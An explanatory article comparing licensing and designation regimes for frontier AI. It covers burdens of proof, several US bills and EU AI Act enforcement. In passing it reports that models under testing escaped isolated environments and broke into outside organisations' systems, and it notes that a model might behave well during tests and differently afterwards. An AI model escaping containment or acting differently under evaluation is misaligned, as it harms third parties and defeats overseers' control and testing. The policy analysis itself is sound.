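# Pre-Market Licensing and Regulator-Initiated Designation of Advanced AI Systems

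## What the two regimes are and where they differ

Pre-market licensing and regulator-initiated designation are two ways for a law to restrict AI systems that could do serious harm. Both require the law to set a danger line, a level of capability or risk above which the authorities restrict or stop a system. They differ in who must show which side of the line a system is on. Under a licensing regime, a developer may not take a step (training a system, using it inside the company, releasing it) until an authority accepts its evidence that the system is below the line. A designation regime lets the developer take the step and continue until an authority establishes that the system has crossed the line.

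Both regimes already govern ordinary goods. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. By contrast, the FDA has no authority to approve vitamin pills and other dietary supplements before sale, and it must show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market. In debates about AI, the medicines model is called approval regulation, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines as required testing whose results inform a regulator's decision on whether to use its veto.

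Existing AI laws are mostly milder than either regime in its pure form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's survey of AI legislation up to June 2026, found that the most demanding US state bills had won little support, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. A hypothetical case therefore shows the difference between the regimes more clearly than any statute in force.

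### One model under both regimes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models usually cost more to develop, can be misused as well as used for ordinary work, and pose risks to society as well as to individual users. Suppose a developer plans a frontier model called Larch, and the law sets its danger line at giving a person with no training in biology substantial help in making a biological weapon.

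Larch begins with training, the long computation that turns data into a model. A licensing law may require the developer to apply and wait for the authority's answer before training starts. For example, *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a paper on the litigation risks of AI legislation, describes a licensing and certification framework that clears a product for development. At this stage the developer has no model to test, so its evidence can only be a forecast based on the planned computing power, the behaviour of smaller models and the security of its data centre. Under designation, the developer can start training when it likes, and the authority may not know that training has begun unless the law contains a separate reporting duty.

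After training, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. For Larch, these might include written questions in virology and a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without. In this example, Larch scores well on the questions, but nobody has run the trial yet.

Under licensing, the developer now has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The case covers only that use, so an argument that two hundred employees can safely use Larch on guarded servers does not carry over to public release. If the law covers internal use, the employees cannot use Larch until the authority accepts the safety case. Under designation, they can start using it the same afternoon, and the developer does not have to submit any document. Some advocates of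 early checks think this stage matters a good deal. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* that thieves could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could accidentally leak it, before any release.

Before release, a developer under licensing submits a second, broader safety case. The authority reads it, asks for more information, and decides whether to allow the release. Larch stays off the market until then. Under designation, the developer picks the release date. The authority can test the public version like any other customer, but it needs a legal power to demand the developer's own results. It then has to make a finding that will survive a challenge in court, and Larch stays on the market in the meantime.

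Six months later, outside researchers find a way to get laboratory advice from Larch that the earlier tests missed. The two regimes now work similarly, because the licensing authority has already approved Larch and must also open a proceeding if it wants withdrawal, meaning removal of a product from use after its introduction. Which side carries the burden in that proceeding depends on the statute. If the developer has published Larch's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, neither authority can recall copies already downloaded.

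### Two burdens, a standard and a default

Larch's story combines several choices that a legislature can make separately. Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two different things, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the question undecided.

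The case shows that the burden of persuasion can decide the outcome. The parents of a Maryland boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan his school district had offered. An administrative law judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the administrative law judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief.

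When a statute is silent, American law usually puts the burden of proof on the party asking for an order, including in agency proceedings. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Court rejected a Labor Department practice that let benefits claimants win when the evidence was evenly balanced. Applied to AI, this rule would tend to put the burden on a developer seeking a licence and on an agency seeking a designation, though a legislature could assign it differently.

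The burden of persuasion and the burden of production can fall on different parties. The parents' best argument in *Schaffer* was that the school district held the relevant knowledge, and that it is unfair to make people prove facts that only their opponent knows. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that Congress had addressed this imbalance by letting parents inspect every record the school held on their child and obtain an independent evaluation, in some cases at public expense. A regulator could make the same argument about an AI developer, and a designation law could adopt a similar solution. The regulator would still have the burden of persuasion, but the developer would have to hand over its test results and give outside evaluators access to the model.

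The analogy is imperfect because a school has normally assessed the child, so records exist. A right to see records is little use to a regulator if the developer never ran the test that matters, as with the missing novice trial for Larch. The law therefore needs a duty to generate evidence as well as a duty to share it. Supplements are at the opposite extreme, under a designation regime that generally imposes neither duty. The FDA notes that a firm generally does not have to provide the evidence behind its safety claims before it sells the product.

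The standard of proof is a further choice, which sets how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden of proof to win. American civil courts mostly use a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, and criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The last element is the default, meaning what the law allows while the question is open. Under the "stay-put" rule in the education statute at issue in *Schaffer*, the child remains in the current placement until the dispute ends, whoever bears the burden. Congress could instead have sent the child to the parents' preferred school in the meantime. For AI the default may matter more than the burden, because if a proceeding takes a year, the default governs a good part of a frontier model's commercial life before any ruling.

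### False clearance and false halt

Any regime can err by letting a dangerous system proceed (a false clearance) or by stopping a system that is not dangerous (a false halt).

When evidence is thin, licensing makes false halts more likely and designation makes false clearances more likely. Larch, for example, has good written scores but is missing a trial. The developer cannot show that Larch is below the line, so under licensing it is withheld, perhaps needlessly. Under designation it goes on sale, perhaps with terrible results, because the agency cannot show that it is above the line.

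The gap between the two regimes depends on the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that Larch is over the danger line. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, a licensing authority approves when *p* is below 50% and a designating authority acts when *p* is above 50%. The regimes therefore differ only at an exact tie, and according to *Schaffer*, "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise". Under a 90% standard, the developer wins its licence only if *p* is at most 10%, and the agency wins its designation only if *p* is at least 90%, so the regimes differ whenever *p* is between those two figures.

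| Probability that Larch is over the line | Licensing, 90% standard | Designation, 90% standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Between 10% and 90% | Stopped | Proceeds |
| 90% or more | Stopped | Stopped |

The choice of regime decides the outcome for every system in the middle band, where neither safety nor danger can be proven to the required standard. If that standard approaches certainty, nearly every system falls into the band, so licensing effectively becomes a ban and designation becomes a power no agency can use. A demand that developers "prove" safety therefore means little unless it specifies how strong the proof must be.

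The calculation works only if someone can estimate *p*, which is doubtful for a new kind of system. The tendency also has exceptions. Licensing will produce false clearances if the authority approves applications with little scrutiny, and designation will produce false halts if the agency may act on mere suspicion.

### Forms in between

Since the burdens, the standard and the default can vary separately, legislatures have built many mixtures.

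| Form | While the question is open | Who must persuade | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification with a waiting period | The step waits for a fixed time, then may go ahead | The agency | Large company mergers |
| Rebuttable presumption | Depends on the surrounding law | Often the party that disputes the presumed fact | Mergers that concentrate a market |
| Registration that can be cancelled | Sale continues | The holder of the registration | Pesticides |
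| Temporary emergency order | The activity stops at once | The agency, often on a lower standard | Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 |

American merger control is the best-known notification system. As the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes it, both companies file data about themselves and their industry and then usually wait 30 days. The agency can demand more documents, which stops the deal until the companies have substantially complied and a second waiting period has passed. After that they may close unless the agency obtains a court order. Although the companies must supply evidence and wait, the government bears the burden of proof. To block a merger permanently, the Justice Department must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the merger would break the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act*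 (2017).

Congress added the waiting period for mergers in 1976, after enforcers complained that undoing a completed merger was like "trying to unscramble an omelet" (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*, 2026). The same argument for prior review applies with some force to model weights that anyone can download.

When a law requires notice and a waiting period, the agency's silence can mean different things. Merging companies may close their deal once the period ends, but the government can still challenge it later. Makers of supplements with a new ingredient must notify the FDA 75 days before sale, and under US federal regulations (eCFR), a failure to reply does not mean the agency has found the ingredient safe. An AI law with a waiting period would need to define what silence means, or developers will present a lapsed deadline as official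 approval.

A rebuttable presumption treats a fact as proven once someone shows a simpler fact, unless the other party disproves it. The merger agencies presume harm to competition when a deal would leave a market highly concentrated, and the companies can rebut this with persuasive evidence. The EU's AI Act bases a presumption on the computing power used in training. Some presumptions are weaker and shift only the burden of producing evidence. In American job-discrimination suits, an employer may have to offer a lawful reason for its decision, but the employee carries the burden of persuasion throughout.

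Pesticide law nearly reverses the merger arrangement. Under *The Hearings*, a set of rules in the eCFR, whoever wants a registration cancelled must present a case first, but "the ultimate burden of persuasion shall rest with the proponent of the registration". The product stays on sale during an ordinary cancellation dispute, and its maker loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A licensing authority that learned of new dangers in Larch after release would have a much stronger position under this rule than under the usual one.

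An emergency order requires less proof than a permanent one, but the restriction is shorter. Similarly, in merger law, the Justice Department needs less evidence for a preliminary injunction, which holds a deal while the case runs, than for a permanent one. Such an order changes the default quickly without changing the final burden of proof.

### What the comparison turns on

Three questions decide which arrangement suits frontier AI. One is how well each handles deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on how likely the outcomes are, and perhaps cannot even list them. Carpenter and Ezell count deep ambiguity about harms among the reasons drug-style approval may suit frontier AI badly, because approval of medicines relies on regulators knowing roughly what could go wrong and how to measure it. Uncertainty can still seem to favour licensing, on the view that developers should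 not release systems that nobody understands.

The two regimes also give developers different incentives to test. A developer that needs a licence has a reason to run the novice trial on Larch, but also a reason to design the trial so that Larch passes. If the only risk is designation, the developer may prefer not to run the trial at all, since a bad result would give the agency grounds to designate Larch.

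The two regimes also create different workloads for the regulator. A licensing authority has to read every application, including those for harmless systems. A designating agency can choose its cases, but it has to find them and then build each one against a company that knows far more about the model than the agency does.

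## Licensing proposals for AI and what developers would have to show

Proposals to license frontier models date from 2023, and the first ones gave little legal detail. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) listed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for the most capable models. The same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. A licence would depend on the developer's procedures, such as risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, so a company with good procedures could presumably keep its licence whatever a particular model could do.

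In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a model act that would create a new federal agency to sort AI systems by level of concern and issue permits for the higher levels. That year Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, an article in *Science*, that developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models. This leaves open what counts as a demonstration, and two later bills in Congress differ widely on that point.

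### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, resembles a licensing law. It would bar anyone from releasing a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

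The developer must participate in the programme and hand over whatever materials the department needs and requests, which may include the model's code, weights and training data, but the test results do not have to be good. The programme must give each participant a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not let the department refuse a release because of what the report contains. If Larch's developer had answered every request, it could release Larch the day after government testers found that it gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon.

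The department's silence would not delay the release either, unless "participate" includes waiting for the tests to finish. The bill does not define the word, though one more sentence would settle its meaning. An agency that wanted to slow a release would have an obvious reason to say that participating includes waiting, and a developer facing penalties of $1 million a day might not want to dispute that reading in court.

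The developer therefore has a burden of production, but no one has a burden of persuasion, because the bill gives the department nothing to decide. The bill defines artificial superintelligence, but the term matters only for the research and advice that the department must provide to Congress.

The bill also does not restrict internal use, because it defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. Its information duties apply once a company takes steps to begin a training run, which makes it a covered developer. The department could therefore ask for details of Larch during training, but could not stop the run.

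A commentator at Chemical Facility Security News (2025) wrote that the bill gives the department no real oversight power but still creates "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would grow into an active one. The text gives some support for that prediction, since it requires the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days, including certification procedures and licensing requirements, and to update the plan every year. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Collecting test data before writing the licensing standard is sensible when nobody yet knows what the tests can show.

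The risk is that the later law will keep the bill's definitions. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which ordinary chatbots do all the time. That definition does little harm as a category for collecting data, but it would block practically every model if the law used it to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

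As of June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter rules in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licence, and the burden of proof differs for each.

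The ban covers the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains. The later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Only the first wording would cover a model that equalled people in many fields but surpassed them in only a few. In both versions, a system also counts as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, regardless of how it performs in other areas.

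Developers cannot apply for permission to build a superintelligence under the bill's ban, so they have nothing to prove in advance. To imprison anyone under the ban, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the system was a superintelligence. The ban is the strictest part of the bill, but for criminal punishment it puts the burden of proof on the government, as a designation regime does.

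According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Senate bill. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. No evidence from a developer could end the pause. Work on these systems would remain illegal if Congress withheld the department's budget or the president left its posts empty.

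The licensing regime would begin after the pause. Any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, as Stan reports. The department would also have to require developers to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' first summary leaves the review process to the new agency's rules and includes neither a standard of proof nor a deadline for decisions. Depending on the standard they set, those rules could produce anything from a routine permit to a near-total ban.

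The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department would watch for. The difference matters a lot to developers, because a ban could make a model illegal if a tester got it to lie even once, while a warning sign would lead to closer scrutiny.

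Individuals who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

Few people expect Congress to pass the bill soon. It had no number when the sponsors unveiled it. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but told Roll Call that his group preferred "a more measured approach". Casar responded to those who prefer voluntary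 commitments that no other industry works that way.

Other calls for prior review come with less legal text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for aviation-style testing in June 2026, and Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for mandatory government review. A mandatory review amounts to licensing only if the reviewer can refuse approval and the developer must wait for a decision, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill meets neither condition.

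### Where to put the gate

Aviation is also the model for a much more detailed design. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, adapted the procedure that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. The scheme applies to any model whose planned training exceeds a large computing threshold, and it has several gates:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timeline and estimates how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
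2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions of legal use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

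This would solve the problem of Larch's missing novice trial. The trial would go on the list while Larch was still in training, so the developer would know it had to run the trial to get a deployment card.

The argument for starting so early is that requiring approval only at release comes too late to prevent theft of the model or harm during internal use. Carpenter and Ezell contrast a trained model with a failed medicine, which can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize it and put it to another use. Salvador lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, among the five main challenges for approval regulation. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, went further and proposed separate licences for training models, operating large data centres and new applications of approved models.

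Events in 2026 strengthened the case for rules that apply before public release. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI disclosed in July that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations from third-party test environments. A rule on public release would not have covered any of these tests.

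These incidents are a problem for licensing too, because licensing requires more testing of dangerous capabilities, and in these cases the testing caused the harm. A training authorisation would therefore need to cover how the developer will contain its later experiments as well as how it will protect the model weights. Salvador's first gate could include this, since the regulator already has to verify safety and security measures there.

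Licensing before training has a serious weakness because evidence about the model is poorest at that stage. Salvador describes "emergent capabilities", sudden jumps in ability that nobody predicted, and recommends estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training to find out how predictable its progress is. If large jumps occur between checkpoints, the estimates in the original application will be of little use. Developers can show that a data centre is secure far more convincingly than they can show that a model that does not exist yet will be harmless, so it makes sense to require evidence of security before training and leave most questions about capabilities until later.

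Salvador defends the aviation model by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure predates the collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes abroad killed 346 people. Certification probably still deserves a good deal of credit for aviation's safety, but it can approve unsafe aircraft even with decades of accident data, which AI regulators do not have.

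| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sanders-Casar bill | Salvador's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 or more operations for the pause | Planned training above a large computing threshold |
| Step blocked | Release | All advanced development during the pause; later, work without a charter and release without approval | Training, then release |
| What the developer must show | That it takes part in testing and hands over requested materials | Whatever the new department's rules require | Security measures and forecasts before training, then experiments for each listed requirement |
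| Standard | None for safety | Absent from the sponsors' first summary | Every item on the list |
| If the agency does nothing | Release can probably go ahead | The pause continues | The developer cannot start training |

### Whether the medicines model fits

Approval works for medicines partly because of conditions that may not hold for other products. Carpenter and Ezell identify six, and frontier AI meets some much better than others.

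The first is an identifiable product. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, and thousands of patients take that same molecule, so their experiences add up to evidence about one product. AI models change more easily. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of data, can alter what a model can do, and so can the software that developers build around it. Suppose Larch's developer wins approval and a customer then fine-tunes Larch on virology papers. The authority may have to review thousands of variants if the law treats each fine-tuned version as a new model, but otherwise the approval covers systems that nobody tested.

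The second condition is that the regulator knows which firms to watch. This holds fairly well now, because training a frontier model costs so much that the main developers are well known. Carpenter and Ezell warn that more efficient algorithms could let many smaller organisations train such models. Companies other than the developer may also deploy a model, and they often lack the access and expertise to test it properly.

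The third, which fits AI worst, concerns known harms and ways to measure them. Many medicines stress the liver, for example, and researchers have standard measurements and statistics for liver damage. AI developers mostly rely on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and testers tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model, unlike a molecule, might behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

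The fourth and fifth conditions are that the regulator can observe testing and development. A company that wants to study a new drug in people has to register it with the FDA first, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about the trial. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone and leave a bad result unrecorded. Development is easier to observe because large training runs need data centres, whose operators can notice them. It will become harder to observe if dangerous models become cheap to train.

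The last condition is that the industry and the professions around it help the regulator. In medicine, relatively few firms work on any one disease, doctors control prescriptions, and insurers generally pay only for recognised products. The AI industry is also concentrated, but it has no close equivalent to the doctors or insurers.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulation itself helped to create several of these conditions for medicines, and they do not conclude that licensing is impossible. The legal category of an "investigational new drug" helps to make a molecule an identifiable product, and the duty to register it makes trials visible. An AI law could likewise define when a modified model counts as new, and require developers to register tests before running them and data centres to report large training runs. Compliance would not be automatic, though. Carpenter and Ezell cite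 a study in which drug companies, five years after the FDA approved their products, had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

No statute can create knowledge of harms that nobody has thought of. Such knowledge is probably the most important of the six conditions, and it also depends least on how well Congress drafts the law.

### The objection that licensing is a ban

Critics of licensing can generalize that last problem and argue that nobody can prove a general-purpose model is safe, because it has too many uses for any set of tests to cover. If testers fail to get dangerous advice from Larch, other testers or other methods might still succeed. Requiring developers to prove safety before they proceed would therefore amount to a ban.

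The objection is right about any law that requires stronger proof of safety than available tests can provide. It also applies to the Sanders-Casar pause, although the sponsors call it a pause and do not claim that developers could pass a test. It does not apply to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which does not require developers to show that their systems are safe.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the law could require a safety case for one stated use instead of proof of safety in general. Larch's developer might argue that novices cannot get substantial help with biological weapons through its public website, and support this with the novice trial, attempts by outside experts to defeat the safeguards, and a plan for monitoring misuse. The authority can challenge each part of that argument. It can also accept the case for the website but reject one for publishing the weights, because the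 developer could no longer monitor misuse.

Salvador's certification basis similarly makes the task finite. The regulator fixes the list of requirements before the final experiments, so the developer knows what would be enough and the regulator cannot keep adding tests. But Salvador counts both a comprehensive set of requirements and reliable experiments for each one among the unsolved challenges. A model could meet every requirement and still cause a kind of harm the list omits.

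The reply therefore rebuts the claim that licensing must be a ban. But because the developer no longer has to rule out every danger, the public bears the risk of any the regulator failed to list. A legislature could shorten the list, which would lead the regulator to clear more unsafe systems by mistake, or add a general requirement to address unforeseen risks, which would revive much of the original objection. Carpenter and Ezell warn against taking such a requirement too far, since being able to imagine a catastrophe does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

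### Constitutional risks in the United States

An American licensing law would also have to survive in court. *Governing AI R&D*, the 2025 paper on litigation risks, examines challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It concludes that lawmakers can regulate effectively if they draft with these challenges in mind.

A licensing requirement could be challenged under the First Amendment as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after speech, but it is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated an encryption program's source code as expression and struck down a licensing rule for its export, but the court later withdrew the opinion. Another appeals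 court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Developers would find it harder to argue that model weights are speech, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody reads billions of weights that way.

If courts treated a release as speech, the burden of proof could shift to the regulator. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a law that required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board. It held that the censor must prove that a film lacks constitutional protection, that any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and that the courts must decide promptly. Under those rules, an AI authority could still make developers apply and wait for a short time, but it would have to justify each refusal, just as it would have to justify each designation under a designation regime.

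A court might not go that far. In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices would have relieved the city of the burden of proof because its officials were not judging the content of particular works, but they still required a time limit for the decision and prompt access to a court. An AI law with no deadline would be vulnerable even under this milder approach. A licensing requirement before training is probably legally safer than one before publication, since it regulates the use of computing power when the developer has nothing to publish.

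Due process is a separate requirement that the government use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. It binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment and Congress through the Fifth. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. A first-time applicant may not qualify for these protections, because under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) they cover a benefit only if the person has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it. A developer has a weak claim if the statute says that the authority "may" approve a model, but a much stronger one if it says that the authority "shall" approve any model that meets listed requirements. A list like Salvador's would therefore give developers more procedural protection and clearer requirements.

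Due process also requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. A defendant facing 20 years in prison under the Sanders-Casar bill could argue that no developer can tell in advance when a system exceeds human performance in "most" domains. A threshold of 10^25 operations is far easier to defend against a fair notice challenge, because an engineer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. However, Salvador warns that a computing threshold may in practice do a poor job of filtering out safe models.

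## Designation in AI law and what regulators would have to show

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission "designate" general-purpose models, but this is milder than in a pure designation regime because a designated model takes on extra legal duties and stays on the market. Two American proposals from 2026, a House bill called the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill by Anthropic, are closer to a pure designation regime. Under both, a developer may proceed until the government establishes a danger and stops the model.

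### The EU procedure

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Measuring these capabilities directly would be slow and open to dispute, so Article 51 adds a rebuttable presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has them. The Commission can change this figure as technology changes.

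Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The Commission therefore learns about large models early, whereas an agency under a pure designation regime might not.

The developer can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject those arguments if they are not well substantiated, so the developer has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion at this step. Suppose Larch used 3 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would struggle to rebut the presumption because the model has good virology scores and there has been no novice trial. Nothing in Article 52 suspends the extra duties while the Commission considers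 the developer's arguments.

If Larch used only 8 × 10^24 operations, the burden of proof moves to the Commission. The Commission can still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to justify the designation using criteria in an annex to the Act, but it does not have to show that harm is imminent. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach is much easier to prove than dangerous knowledge of biology, but it is weak evidence of such knowledge.

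A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for reassessment after six months, if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. The Commission may decline to reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The developer of a model in this class must test it, including with adversarial attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. To stop a model, the Commission has to use a separate power in Article 93. It can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate, and can fine a developer that refuses. The EU therefore gets test results from developers well before it has to decide whether to stop a model.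 American designation of large financial firms similarly adds supervision without closing the firm.

### The first months of EU enforcement

The Commission's AI Office could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office also has new sources of evidence. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the scientific panel of 60 experts has met, and the Commission has opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer.

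The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the Commission did not name the developers that received it. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report from 11 October, instead describes more than 30 companies as answering questions about safety and security, so it is unclear how many developers had to explain their safety measures.

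These requests are a preliminary step and, as Arab 48 points out, do not establish that any company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the year's incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. Most uses of the new powers that the press had reported by December were demands for information. They show that the Commission can make developers produce evidence, but reveal very little about how it would handle a contested designation.

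Some models also have more time. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The bill places developers in three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

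| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
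| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The bill requires licences for verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations, but does not require developers to get approval for particular models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences and could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. The verifier would assess whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would report at least every six months. It could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models that the company uses only internally.

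This is a serious answer to the problem that the developer knows more than the regulator. A verifier that noticed Larch's missing novice trial could recommend running it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The listed penalties cover matters such as refusing access or failing to file a report, but they do not expressly cover a developer that replies without carrying out the recommendation. The department's later rules might close that gap.

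The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from one of several causes, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

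The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

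A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose the information behind the order and has "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules use the phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Debarment, which lasts longer, requires a preponderance of the evidence. If courts borrowed the procurement meaning of "adequate evidence", the Secretary could win without showing that the danger was more likely than not. The Secretary conducts the hearing or picks the officer who does, so the department that issued the order would also decide whether to uphold it.

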